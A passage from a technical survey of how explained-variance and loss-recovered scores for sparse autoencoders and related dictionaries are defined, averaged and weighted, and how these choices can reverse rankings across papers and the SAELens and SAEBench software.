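When competing SAEs are within a percent or two of each other, a small difference in their exponents can reverse the ranking. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, for instance, lost only one comparison, by about 0.4% in mean squared error. At $s = 0.5$, an exponent difference of 0.01 in the right direction would reverse a lead of that size.

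Random scatter around the power law doesn't change the ratio if it multiplies the error by a factor that doesn't depend on $w$, because both scores are then multiplied by the same number. Other departures from the model matter more. If a handful of tokens are enormous, the lognormal curve understates their share of the variance, and the pooled score depends on how well each dictionary reconstructs them. A dictionary's error could also follow one exponent on small tokens and another on large ones. The model is useful for judging how much unevenness a reversal takes, but the test for a reversal is to compare the signs of the two means of $d$, which anyone with the per-token errors can compute directly.

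### Averaging over batches

Evaluation code usually processes tokens in batches because the activations of millions of tokens need a lot of memory. An easy approach is to calculate the pooled FVU within each batch and average the results. This batch-averaged FVU is a third score, which equals the per-sample score when each batch contains one token and the pooled score when a single batch contains all the tokens.

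For batch sizes in between, the relevant fact from survey sampling is that a ratio of sums from a small sample is biased. Suppose $n$ tokens are a random draw from a very large population whose pooled FVU is $R$. If $\hat{R}_n$ is the pooled FVU of those $n$ tokens, then approximately

$$E[\hat{R}_n] - R \approx \frac{R}{n}\left(\gamma_w^2 - \rho\,\gamma_w \gamma_e\right),$$

where $\gamma_w$ and $\gamma_e$ are the coefficients of variation of $w$ and $e$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between $e$ and $w$. Gregoire and Salas (2009) give the formula for estimated totals, with an extra term for finite populations, and trace it to Cochran's textbook.

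This bias shrinks as $1/n$, unlike the gap between the per-sample and pooled scores. For dictionary A it is about $0.010/n$, so a pooled score from two million tokens would be off by around $5 \times 10^{-9}$, which is negligible. But in a batch-averaged score, $n$ is the number of tokens in a batch rather than in the dataset, so the bias is larger.

We can score A on batches of two random tokens from the same 80:20 mix, with $\mu$ fixed at the dataset mean. Both tokens are large in 64% of batches, and the batch FVU is then 20/200, or 0.10. In 32% of batches there is one of each, which gives 14/105, or 0.133. In the remaining 4% both are small, which gives 8/10, or 0.80. The average is 0.139, well above the pooled 0.109, because batches of small tokens have high FVUs and count as much as any other batch despite having very little variance.

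| Tokens per batch | A, exact | A, by the $1/n$ formula | B, exact | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.136 | B |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.114 | 0.124 | B |
| 3 | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.122 | A |
| 4 | 0.113 | 0.111 | 0.122 | A |
| 10 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.121 | A |
| Very large | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.121 | A |

Increasing the batch size from two tokens to three changes which dictionary ranks first, even though the dictionaries and the population of tokens stay the same. The table also shows that the formula, which is a large-sample approximation, misses most of the bias for batches of one or two tokens.

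Running more batches makes the average more precise, but with batches of two it still converges to 0.139. Survey statisticians ran into the same problem when they divided a population into many groups, or strata, and took a small sample from each. According to Worthley, Leo Goodman and Hartley warned that the biases of the separate ratios often have the same sign. The total bias over $k$ strata is then $k$ times the bias of one. The variance also grows in proportion to $k$, but squared bias grows as $k^2$, so with enough strata it dominates the total error.

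The covariance identity applies here too, with batches in place of tokens. For batches of equal size, let $F_b$ be the pooled FVU of batch $b$ and $W_b$ its total variance, with $\bar{W}$ the mean of $W_b$ over batches. Then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{batch-averaged}} - \text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(F_b, W_b)}{\bar{W}}.$$

This is exact at any batch size and doesn't assume that tokens arrive in random order, which they may not in practice. If a batch holds a few long documents and activation sizes differ between documents, the batch totals will vary more than they would with random draws, and a batch of 1,000 tokens may behave like a much smaller batch of randomly drawn tokens.

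For A and B, the bias is negligible at any realistic batch size, but very large tokens can make it substantial. In the earlier case, where one token in a thousand has 10,000 times the variance of the rest, a dictionary with a relative error of 0.01 on the large tokens and 0.30 on the others has a pooled FVU of 0.036 and a per-sample FVU of 0.300. About 37% of random 1,000-token batches contain no large tokens and have an FVU of 0.30, which raises the batch-averaged score to 0.130. With 10,000 tokens per batch, the score falls to 0.039. Two laboratories could therefore use the same formula on the same SAE and get scores that differ by a factor of three, only because one had enough memory for larger batches.

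The bias is easy to avoid by keeping running totals of $e$ and $w$ across batches and dividing once at the end. If only batch-averaged scores are available, a method by Maurice Quenouille can remove much of the bias. The leading part of the bias is proportional to $1/n$, so doubling the batch size halves that part, and subtracting the score at the smaller size from twice the score at the larger size cancels it. For dictionary A, the scores at 5 and 10 tokens per batch are 0.1116 and 0.1098, which gives an estimate of 0.1080, close to the true pooled value of 0.1086. At 2 and 4 tokens per batch, the method overcorrects badly and gives 0.088. Worthley reports a similar warning from Cochran, who did not expect such corrections to help with small samples inside strata.

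### When each average is the best estimator

A well-known result in regression theory concerns these two averages, but it may not settle which one to use. Royall introduces it in *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory* with the example of 32 American hospitals. The number of patients a hospital discharges in a month is roughly proportional to its number of beds, at 3.1 patients per bed, and larger hospitals scatter more widely around this line. The task is to estimate the slope as precisely as possible.

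For a dictionary, the equivalent model is

$$e_t = \beta w_t + u_t, \qquad E[u_t] = 0, \qquad \text{Var}(u_t) = \sigma^2 w_t^{\,p},$$

with no correlation between the deviations $u_t$ of different tokens. The slope $\beta$ is the FVU that all tokens share, and $p$ describes how fast the scatter around the trend grows with token variance. The "best linear unbiased" estimator is the one with the lowest variance among all weighted sums of the $e_t$ that are right on average. To find it, one minimises the squared deviations after dividing each by $w_t^{\,p}$, which yields

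$$\hat{\beta}_p = \frac{\sum_t w_t^{1-p}\, e_t}{\sum_t w_t^{2-p}} = \frac{\sum_t w_t^{2-p}\, r_t}{\sum_t w_t^{2-p}}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ratio of sums, or pooled FVU. With $p = 2$ every weight is 1, and it is the mean of ratios, or per-sample FVU. (With $p = 0$, where the scatter is the same for all tokens, the weights are $w^2$, which favours large tokens even more than the pooled score does.)

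This is because each token's relative error is a noisy estimate of $\beta$, with variance $\sigma^2 w_t^{\,p-2}$. If $p = 1$, a token with ten times the variance $w_t$ gives an estimate with a tenth of the noise variance, so it should get ten times the weight. If $p = 2$, all the estimates are equally noisy and should get equal weight.

Choosing the wrong one makes the estimate less precise. Van Dyke (1964), in *Fitting y = βx When the Variance Depends on x*, calculated the loss for ten evenly spaced values of $x$, the variable that corresponds to $w$. When the true $p$ was 1, the mean of ratios had 61% more variance than the ratio of sums. When it was 2, the ratio of sums had 27% more variance than the mean of ratios. Van Dyke therefore preferred the ratio of sums when $p$ is known only to lie between 1 and 2, because its worst-case loss of precision is smaller. Snowdon (1992), in a forestry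 journal, cites a similar conclusion, based partly on experience, that the ratio of means (which equals the ratio of sums) is relatively robust, while the mean of ratios can be erratic.

Brewer and Gregoire believe the model first appeared in a 1938 paper on agricultural crops, and Worthley credits Cochran with the proof for $p = 1$. The model became controversial in 1970, when Royall argued that statisticians should base their inferences on models like this one rather than on the random selection of the sample. Brewer, who traces his own position to a paper he wrote in 1963, thought they should use both.

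Measuring $p$ to pick the matching score relies on the model's assumption of a single $\beta$, meaning that the expected relative error is the same for tokens of every size. Under that assumption, both scores estimate $\beta$, so the expected gap between them is zero and they differ only in how noisy they are. But the choice of score matters for rankings when relative error depends on size, and then there is no shared $\beta$ for either score to estimate.

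Dictionary A illustrates the problem. A straight line through its two kinds of token is $e = 3.68 + 0.063\,w$, which does not pass through the origin. Royall points out that a constant like this 3.68 biases the ratio estimator unless the sample has the same average size as the population. It also drives the two scores apart. For any trend of the form $e = \alpha + \beta w$, the gap is

$$\alpha\left(\overline{1/w} - 1/\bar{w}\right),$$

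where $\overline{1/w}$ is the mean of the reciprocals. That mean is never below the reciprocal of the mean, so a positive $\alpha$ always raises the per-sample score relative to the pooled one. For A the gap is again $3.68 \times (0.048 - 0.0123) = 0.131$. No value of $p$ enters the calculation.

Noise is also a minor concern at the scale of an SAE evaluation. With two million independent tokens in the same mix, the standard error of A's per-sample score would be about 0.0002, several hundred times smaller than the gap. Van Dyke's percentages matter a great deal with only 32 hospitals, but a researcher with two million tokens can estimate either score almost perfectly and needs other grounds for choosing which to report.

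## Other averaging choices: centring, coordinates, layers and loss

Two researchers can pool the same tokens, divide once at the end, and still report different percentages for the same SAE. One may measure activations from their mean and the other from zero. If the SAE covers several layers, they may also combine the layers differently. These choices affect how much each direction or layer counts toward the score, much as the choice between pooled and per-sample FVU affects how much each token counts. Some of them can also change how SAEs rank.

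### Distance from the mean or from zero

Some papers divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation vector instead of its squared distance from the mean. Pooled over tokens, this uncentred score is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{uncentred}} = \frac{\sum_t e_t}{\sum_t \lVert x_t \rVert^2} = \text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} \times \frac{\bar{w}}{\bar{w} + \lVert \mu \rVert^2}.$$

The second step holds because the average squared length equals the average token variance plus the squared length of the mean. The extra factor is never above 1, so skipping the subtraction can raise a dictionary's score but never lower it. In the ten-token example, $\bar{w}$ is 81. If $\lVert \mu \rVert^2$ is 729, the average squared length is 810, and dictionary A's explained variance rises from 89.1% to 98.9%. A dictionary that always outputs $\mu$ would score 90%, even though it explains none of the variance.

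The factor is the same for every dictionary, so the pooled ranking doesn't change. The per-sample ranking can, because each token has its own denominator:

$$\lVert x_t \rVert^2 = w_t + \lVert \mu \rVert^2 + 2\,\mu \cdot (x_t - \mu).$$

Suppose every token's deviation is at right angles to $\mu$, so that the last term is zero. The small tokens, with $w = 5$, then have a squared length of 734, and the large ones, with $w = 100$, have 829. A token can therefore have a long activation vector and still lie very close to the mean. (The opposite also happens: a vector of length zero would have a token variance of 729.)

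Because the denominators are so similar, the small tokens lose their extra weight. The uncentred per-sample score is 0.0107 for A and 0.0119 for B, so A ranks first, although B wins easily on the centred version (0.136 against 0.24 for A). Two papers that both divide token by token could rank A and B differently only because one subtracted the mean. One advantage of the uncentred version is that its denominators don't approach zero for tokens near the mean. The earlier token with $w = 0.01$ and $e = 2$ had a relative error of 200, but without centring its ratio would be about 0.003.

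*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports both uncentred and centred scores for sparse replacements of a chess model's layers. For every replacement, the average length of the error divided by the average length of the activation was below 0.3, and centred explained variance was above 0.6. The same replacement could have an error ratio of 0.3 and leave 40% of the variance unexplained, although the first figure looks much better. The ratio uses lengths that are not squared, so if lengths were about equal across tokens, a ratio of 0.3 would mean that the error had 9% of the activation's squared length. That would equal 40% of the variance if the mean activation accounted for about 78% of the squared length.

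Scores also depend on which version of the activations the formula is applied to. If researchers scale each vector to length one before scoring, the squared error becomes $e_t / \lVert x_t \rVert^2$. Pooled FVU in that space therefore ranks dictionaries exactly as the uncentred per-sample score does in the original space. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs work on vectors scaled this way, after the mean of each vector's coordinates is subtracted. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* scored one of these dictionaries in both spaces. The FVU outside the first principal component was 10.9 times the total FVU in the original space, compared with 1.03 times in the normalised space.

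Evaluation code may also estimate $\mu$ separately in each batch. This shrinks the denominator, because the tokens in a batch are on average closer to their own mean than to the dataset mean. For $n$ random tokens, the average denominator is multiplied by $(n-1)/n$, which doubles FVU at two tokens per batch but raises it by only 0.02% at 4,096. The effect is larger if batches differ systematically, for example because each holds a few long documents. Centring on batch means removes the variance between batches from the denominator, so if that variance is a quarter of the total, a pooled FVU of 0.12 becomes 0.16.

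As long as the code sums over all batches before dividing, the denominator is still the same for every dictionary and the ranking stands. Per-sample FVU is more sensitive. With a batch mean, a token's expected denominator is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^2 w_t + \frac{n-1}{n^2}\,\bar{w}.$$

In batches of ten, this raises the small tokens' denominators from 5 to 11.3 on average and lowers the large tokens' from 100 to 88.3. The batch size therefore affects token weights even without averaging over batches.

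### One ratio per coordinate

In his LessWrong post, Heimersheim also mentioned a third version of FVU, which he credited to Josh Engels. It computes the FVU of each coordinate separately and then averages. Let $E_i$ be the mean squared error in coordinate $i$ and $V_i$ the variance in that coordinate. Then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{per-coordinate}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{E_i}{V_i}, \qquad \text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i E_i}{\sum_i V_i}.$$

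The pooled score weights each coordinate by its variance, while the per-coordinate score weights all coordinates equally. In the per-coordinate score, a coordinate that barely varies therefore counts as much as one that varies a lot, and it can easily have a high FVU because even a tiny error may be large compared with its variance.

The result depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and each of two dictionaries makes errors that are also uncorrelated between the coordinates.

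| | Dictionary C | Dictionary D | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in coordinate 1 (variance 100) | 1 | 3 | C |
| Squared error in coordinate 2 (variance 1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | D |
| Pooled FVU | 0.015 | 0.031 | C |
| Per-coordinate FVU | 0.255 | 0.065 | D |
| Per-coordinate FVU, axes rotated by 45° | 0.015 | 0.031 | C |

After the rotation, both new coordinates have a variance of 50.5 and each gets half of the total error, so the per-coordinate score equals the pooled score and C ranks first again, even though the activations and reconstructions are the same. Pooled and per-sample FVU don't have this problem, because they depend only on distances, which rotation doesn't change.

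The axes of a real model may not be arbitrary, though. Massive activations, the unusually large values that dominate the variance in many models, are concentrated in a few coordinates. A vector in Qwen-2.5-7B has 3,584 coordinates, so the per-coordinate score would give each a weight of about 0.03%. That would stop the massive activations from hiding errors in other coordinates, but it would also give the least active coordinates the same weight as the rest.

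Whitening applies a similar idea in training, by rotating the activations onto their principal components and rescaling those to roughly equal variance. On Qwen-2.5-7B, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that an SAE trained on whitened activations had 39.4% less error outside the first principal component than a standard SAE, but 2.4 times as much total error. The standard SAE therefore ranks higher than the whitened one if directions count by their variance, but lower if the first principal component is left out. A third SAE, which received the first principal component separately and only had to reconstruct the rest, beat the standard SAE on both measures.

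### Several layers, one percentage

Crosscoders reconstruct several layers at once. So do cross-layer transcoders, in which an element that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Each layer $\ell$ has its own mean squared error $E_\ell$ and variance $V_\ell$, and there are two obvious ways to combine $L$ of them:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{layer-averaged}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{E_\ell}{V_\ell}, \qquad \text{FVU}_{\text{concatenated}} = \frac{\sum_\ell E_\ell}{\sum_\ell V_\ell}.$$

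The second is the pooled FVU computed after joining each token's vectors from all layers into one long vector. It weights each layer by that layer's variance.

Suppose the variance is 10 at an early layer and 1,000 at a late one. A crosscoder with an FVU of 0.40 at the early layer and 0.10 at the late one has a mean FVU of 0.25. A second crosscoder, with FVUs of 0.10 and 0.12, has a mean of 0.11, so it ranks higher. If we concatenate the layers before computing FVU, the first scores 0.103 and the second 0.120, so the ranking reverses.

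A commenter on Heimersheim's post was averaging the separate FVUs of a crosscoder's layers and asked whether to concatenate the layers instead. The person who replied advised against concatenating because the layers might have very different norms and baseline variances, and suggested averaging the layers' scores if they were all similar and otherwise quoting them separately. This is sensible advice for describing one dictionary, since similar scores have about the same average under any weights, but it is less reliable for ranking two dictionaries whose scores are close.

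Raw activations do tend to grow with depth. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, measured this in the Pythia models and chose their training loss accordingly. They trained a single SAE on the residual streams of all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example, and minimised layer-averaged FVU. Raw squared error would have pushed the SAE to prioritise the layers with the largest activations. Their results also show how little the two measures can have in common across models. From Pythia-410m to Pythia-1b, mean squared error quadrupled, from 0.113 to 0.455, while FVU rose only from 0.081 to 0.095. (They had started with concatenated vectors but gave them up, mainly because one code shared by all layers makes it hard to follow how information moves between layers.)

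By contrast, the standard crosscoder loss trains a crosscoder to do well on the concatenated score, unless someone rescales the layers first. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) write the loss's reconstruction term as the average over layers of the raw squared error, which is the concatenated squared error divided by $L$.

Rescaling is common, but it doesn't fully equalise the layers' weights in concatenated FVU. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) scales each layer's activations to a mean squared length of one before training multi-layer models, because raw norms can differ by orders of magnitude. The layers can still differ in variance after this scaling. If the mean activation accounts for 90% of the squared length at one layer and 10% at another, their variances after scaling are 0.1 and 0.9, so concatenated FVU would give the second layer nine times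 the weight of the first.

In a recent comparison of cross-layer transcoders, the scores were close enough that the weight given to each layer could change the ranking. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions trained on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, each with a budget of 360 active elements per token. One had to use ten elements in every layer, and the other could distribute them freely. The free version had the lower layer-averaged FVU, 27.07% against 27.64%. It was better in the first 27 layers, by up to 2.0 points, and worse in the last nine, by up to 2.2 points, because it had moved most of its budget away from them.

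If the free version lost one point on average in the last nine layers, it must have gained about 1.09 points on average in the others. The ranking would then reverse once the last nine layers held more than 52% of the total weight, compared with 25% in a plain average. Concatenating raw outputs could produce weights like that if the late layers were several times as variable as the rest. Zhuo and colleagues argue for shifting weight toward the hard middle layers instead, where the free version was 1.3 to 1.6 points better. They think the gain matters most there and that the plain average understates it. A third design, based on JumpReLU, was worse than the free version in every layer, so no choice of layer weights could put it ahead.

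Larger gaps between scores are less likely to be reversed by the choice of average. *SharedSAE* (2026), on image-generating diffusion models, reports an FVU, averaged over four blocks, of 0.400 for one shared dictionary and 0.492 for separate SAEs. This lead is 16 times as large as the one between the two transcoders.

Multi-layer methods can also change what the dictionary has to explain. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear map with a constant term to predict each selected layer from the previous one, and trains an SAE only on the residual, the part the map gets wrong. Suppose a layer has a variance of 100, the map accounts for 70, and the SAE leaves 6 of the remaining 30 unexplained. The SAE explains 80% of the residual variance, and the map and SAE together explain 94% of the original variance.

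In practice the gap is smaller, because the map has to start from the reconstruction of the previous layer, and errors there carry over. On Pythia-1.4B, across four sparsity levels, the residualised SAEs explained 69.6% to 83.2% of the residual variance and 78.0% to 86.4% of the original variance. Ordinary SAEs explained 82.3% to 90.2% of the original variance, more than the residualised SAEs at every sparsity level.

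The ordinary SAEs nevertheless raised the language model's loss more in most of the tests. When Poduval and colleagues replaced all four selected layers and gave every SAE the clean activations as input, the residualised SAEs kept the loss lower at every sparsity level. When each SAE instead received activations already altered by the earlier replacements, the ordinary SAEs were better with very few active elements, and the residualised ones were better with 160 or 320 per layer. On Gemma-2-9B, this second kind of replacement raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with residualised SAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary ones. The comparison isn't entirely like for like, because the residualised reconstruction of a later layer also uses the active elements of the earlier ones. Even so, explained variance and loss clearly ranked the same dictionaries differently.

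### Loss recovered is a ratio too

With the same symbols as before, loss recovered can be rewritten as 1 minus a ratio of two increases in loss:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{H^* - H_{\text{orig}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}.$$

The Gated SAE paper (Rajamanoharan and colleagues) averages each of the three losses over an evaluation dataset and then divides once. On a fixed dataset and at a fixed layer, $H_0$ and $H_{\text{orig}}$ are the same for every dictionary. Loss recovered therefore decreases linearly with $H^*$, and the dictionary with the lowest substituted loss always has the highest score. Pooled FVU and mean squared error rank dictionaries identically for the same reason.

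The agreement can fail if the code computes loss recovered in each batch and then averages the results. In an example with two batches of equal size, zeroing raises the loss by 10 in the first (from 2 to 12) and by 4 in the second (from 3 to 7).

| | Dictionary E | Dictionary F | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in loss, batch 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | E |
| Increase in loss, batch 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | F |
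| Average increase in loss | 0.25 | 0.30 | E |
| Loss recovered, computed once | 96.4% | 95.7% | E |
| Loss recovered, averaged over batches | 95.3% | 96.3% | F |

The same increase in loss lowers the score 2.5 times as much in the second batch, where zeroing raises the loss less. Batches of many thousands of mixed tokens probably differ much less than these two, so the ranking would reverse only if two autoencoders had very close scores. Dividing token by token would be far worse here than for FVU, because the denominator can be negative. Token variance is never negative, but a zeroed model will sometimes give a token a higher probability than the intact model does.

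The zero baseline, which makes most scores look high, has drawn more criticism than the averaging. In an online discussion of the Gated SAE paper, one reader guessed that GPT-2 would recover 90% of GPT-4's loss on this scale, despite having only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities.

*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) reports validation losses for a smaller model that predicts cell types: 2.48 for the original model, 4.63 with transcoders in place of its MLPs, and 12.67 with the MLPs removed. The loss recovered is therefore 79%, even though the transcoders almost double the loss. If the losses are in natural logarithms, the transcoders reduce the model's typical probability for the correct next token by a factor of about 8.6.

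The Gated SAE team largely accepted the criticism. One member called the zero baseline "pretty sketchy" and preferred to replace activations with their mean, especially in the residual stream, but thought this didn't matter when comparing Gated SAEs with ordinary ones, because changing the baseline only rescales the scores. The team had kept zeros mostly to match earlier work at Anthropic. Zeros are also easier to explain, since a mean baseline requires saying which data the mean comes from. The reader suggested measuring how much less compute could train a model with the same loss. The team considered this useful but resource-intensive, because it requires knowing the losses of smaller models.

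Changing the baseline from zeros to the mean affects loss recovered much as centring affects FVU. In the example that introduced loss recovered, the score would fall from 95% to 90% if the mean baseline gave a loss of 7 instead of the 12 that zeros give. The order of the dictionaries stays the same, as the Gated SAE team argued.

Their argument covers only comparisons at the same place in the same model. An SAE that adds 0.1 to the loss scores 99% where zeroing the activations adds 10, but 90% where zeroing them adds 1. Averaging loss recovered over layers therefore brings back the weighting problem. McDougall and colleagues avoid the zeroing baseline by reporting the increase in loss directly. They found that this increase was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for those on MLP or attention outputs, even though FVU was roughly comparable across all three.

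## Which definition papers and software use

Most recent papers that write out a formula for explained variance use a pooled one, though the exact formula varies. The formula used in software is harder to establish because it can change between versions. According to Heimersheim, SAELens and SAEBench both did the division separately for each token in 2025, so their scores would not have matched those of most papers.

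### Formulas in papers

In 2024, papers usually defined the score in a sentence of prose. *Jumping Ahead* and *Gemma Scope* both describe averaging over tokens before dividing, so both define pooled FVU. *Gemma Scope* treats this as the same quantity as the "normalized loss" of Gao and colleagues, and masks padding and start- and end-of-sequence tokens before averaging.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give an equation. Their benchmark tests SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so that researchers can check whether an SAE found the right ones. For an activation $a$ and its reconstruction $\hat{a}$, explained variance is

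$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E\,\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2}{E\,\lVert a \rVert_2^2 - \lVert E\,a \rVert_2^2}.$$

The denominator equals the average token variance $\bar{w}$, so this is also the pooled score. The data contain no text, so there are no special tokens to leave out. The activations are fairly even in size, with an average length of 28 and a standard deviation of 5.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, both from 2026, pool as well.

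*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on SAEs whose elements can stay active over several tokens, has a formula that looks equivalent but isn't quite:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \text{Var}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)}{\sum_i \text{Var}(x_i)}.$$

Here $i$ runs over coordinates, and each variance is taken over all the scored tokens. The numerator is the variance of the error, whereas pooled FVU uses its mean square. If $m$ is the average of $x_t - \hat{x}_t$ over tokens, then

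$$\text{FVU}_{\text{error variance}} = \text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} - \frac{\lVert m \rVert_2^2}{\bar{w}}.$$

A dictionary whose reconstructions are all off by the same vector would get a perfect score on the error-variance version. The missing term can also reverse a ranking. Suppose $\bar{w}$ is 100, one dictionary has a mean squared error of 10, of which 2 comes from a constant offset, and another has an error of 9 and no offset. The second is better on pooled FVU (0.09 versus 0.10) but worse on the error-variance version (0.09 versus 0.08).

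For an ordinary SAE the two should nearly agree. The decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ adds the same vector to every reconstruction, and the derivative of the mean squared error with respect to it is $-2m$. Training therefore pushes $m$ towards zero, at least on the training data. An offset could still appear if researchers evaluate the SAE on other text or leave out different tokens, or if the SAE has no decoder bias. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested one such design, the Matching Pursuit SAE, which chooses its active elements one at a time.

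In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, the half-sentence about what the variance runs over matters a great deal. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) defines its main metric as

$$\text{FVU}(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

without such an explanation beside the formula. If the variance runs over tokens, this is the error-variance score. If it runs over the coordinates of one vector, it is a ratio for a single token, and someone still has to average it over tokens, which makes it a relative of the per-sample score. In most numerical libraries, the two readings differ by one argument. The paper uses this metric to argue that one SAE trained for several sparsity levels matches or beats JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained for a single level each.

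Unlike the usual pooled score, the one in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* has an uncentred denominator and leaves out tokens with enormous activations, including the first token of every sample. The paper calls this score explained variance, "as is customary", but unusually it also states that the score is a share of squared length.

A written definition of explained variance may not specify how the score is averaged. Joseph Bloom, who later led the development of SAELens, trained an early set of SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. The training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, describes explained variance as based on mean squared error normalised by the overall variance. This sounds like the pooled score, but the description doesn't specify whether the code averaged before dividing. The release post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers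 of GPT2-Small*, gives 99.15% for layer 0 and 98.37% for layer 1, and a reader would need the code to know how these figures were averaged.

*Language Model SAEs*, a code repository from the OpenMOSS group, defines explained variance even more vaguely, as the proportion of the activations' variance that the SAE explains. This definition fits almost every formula discussed so far. OpenMOSS also released Llama Scope, a suite of 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

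### SAELens and SAEBench

The evidence for SAELens is a line of code. In the discussion under his LessWrong post, Heimersheim quoted the step that produces the final number:

```
metrics[f"{metric_name}"] = torch.cat(metric_values).mean().item()
```

By this point the code has divided each token's squared error by its variance. `torch.cat` joins the ratios from all batches into one list, and `mean()` averages that list. Every token therefore has the same weight, even if some batches hold fewer tokens than others. The result is the per-sample score rather than the batch-averaged one.

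The evidence that SAEBench used the same formula is Heimersheim's statement. Karvonen and colleagues don't confirm it in the benchmark's paper, where they name mean squared error and loss recovered as their fidelity measures and give no formula for explained variance. All evaluations mask padding and the start and end markers, because some existing SAEs, including Gemma Scope's, were not trained on them. The basic metrics use 128-token sequences of web text, with 3,200 sequences (about 410,000 tokens) for loss recovered and 32,000 (about 4.1 million) for sparsity.

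Heimersheim compared clustering with SAEs using mismatched definitions of variance explained. He replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster, which amounts to an SAE with one active element, and scored the result with the pooled formula. The clusters explained up to 90% of the variance. In SAEBench's figures, only SAEs with more than 100 active elements did as well. He withdrew the comparison after correcting for the difference in definitions. He had also forgotten to subtract the mean, but fixing that barely changed the results.

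He was discussing a change with SAEBench's developers and expected SAELens to follow. It is unconfirmed whether or when either default changed. Decode Research, the organisation behind SAELens, released 20 versions between 8 September and 28 October 2025, numbered 6.11.1 to 6.20.1. None of the release notes (*Releases*, 2025) for these versions mentions explained variance.

Two of those versions could still have affected scores. Version 6.13.1 fixed an option that puts a start-of-sequence marker before each text, and this fix may change the tokens in an evaluation. Version 6.14.2 changed the default behaviour of the library's evaluation function, `run_evals()`, to match the library's command-line tool. Decode Research's notes for versions 6.15.0 to 6.20.1 mostly concern new kinds of SAE, loading and training.

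A change to the formula could have come before September or after October. The *sae-lens* page on the package index piwheels lists nine full releases between 28 May and 18 July 2025 alone, including version 6.0.0, a major rewrite that broke older code. The SAELens migration guide lists five aims for that rewrite, including simpler configuration and training on models other than language models, none of which concerns evaluation metrics. It is also unconfirmed whether SAELens kept the per-sample formula under another name.

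SAEBench keeps an old version as a complete copy of the software rather than as a renamed metric. According to the software package's description, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the `stable_paper_version` branch fixes the version of every dependency and reproduces all the results from the paper. The main version continues to change with SAELens and other libraries. The results browser also labels its data by release, and Karvonen and colleagues direct readers to "SAEBench - Jan 25" for the suite with seven SAE designs. Anyone citing a SAEBench score should therefore also name the release or branch.

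A change of formula would probably be visible in the scores, because noise hides small differences much less in reconstruction metrics than in many of SAEBench's other metrics. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls SAEBench the de facto standard and tests how well its metrics distinguish similar SAEs. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics differed between the variants by clearly more than chance, and four of those seven were the basic reconstruction metrics. For his own reference curve, Chanin used mean squared error, which gives the same ranking as pooled explained variance regardless of how the explained-variance code computes its score.

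### The definitions side by side

In the table, $e$ is squared error and $w$ is token variance, as before. The "token mean" column shows whether averaging (or summing) over tokens comes before or after the division. "Code" means the formula comes from the software, and "paper" means it comes from a publication. Entries with a question mark are unconfirmed.

| Source | Date | Unexplained share | Centred | Token mean | Tokens left out | Basis |
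|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | June 2024 | $\sum e / \sum w$ | Yes | Before | ? | Paper, as restated in *Gemma Scope* |
| *Jumping Ahead* | July 2024 | $\sum e / \sum w$ | Yes | Before | Special tokens | Paper |
| Lieberum and colleagues | August 2024 | $\sum e / \sum w$ | Yes | Before | Padding, start, end | Paper |
| SAELens | 2025 | Mean of $e/w$ | Yes | After | ? | Code, quoted by Heimersheim |
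| SAEBench | 2025 | Mean of $e/w$ | Yes | After | Padding, start, end | Code, reported by Heimersheim |
| *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* | May 2025 | Var(error) / Var(activation) | Yes | ? | ? | Paper |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | February 2026 | $\sum e / \sum w$ | Yes | Before | None (no text) | Paper |
| *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* | May 2026 | $\sum e / \sum w$ | Yes | Before | ? | Paper |
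| *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* | July 2026 | Var(error) / Var(activation) | Yes | Before | ? | Paper |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | November 2026 | $\sum e / \sum w$ | Yes | Before | ? | Paper |
| *Deep Latents, Long Memory* | November 2026 | $\sum e / \sum \lVert x \rVert^2$ | No | Before | First token, other massive ones | Paper |
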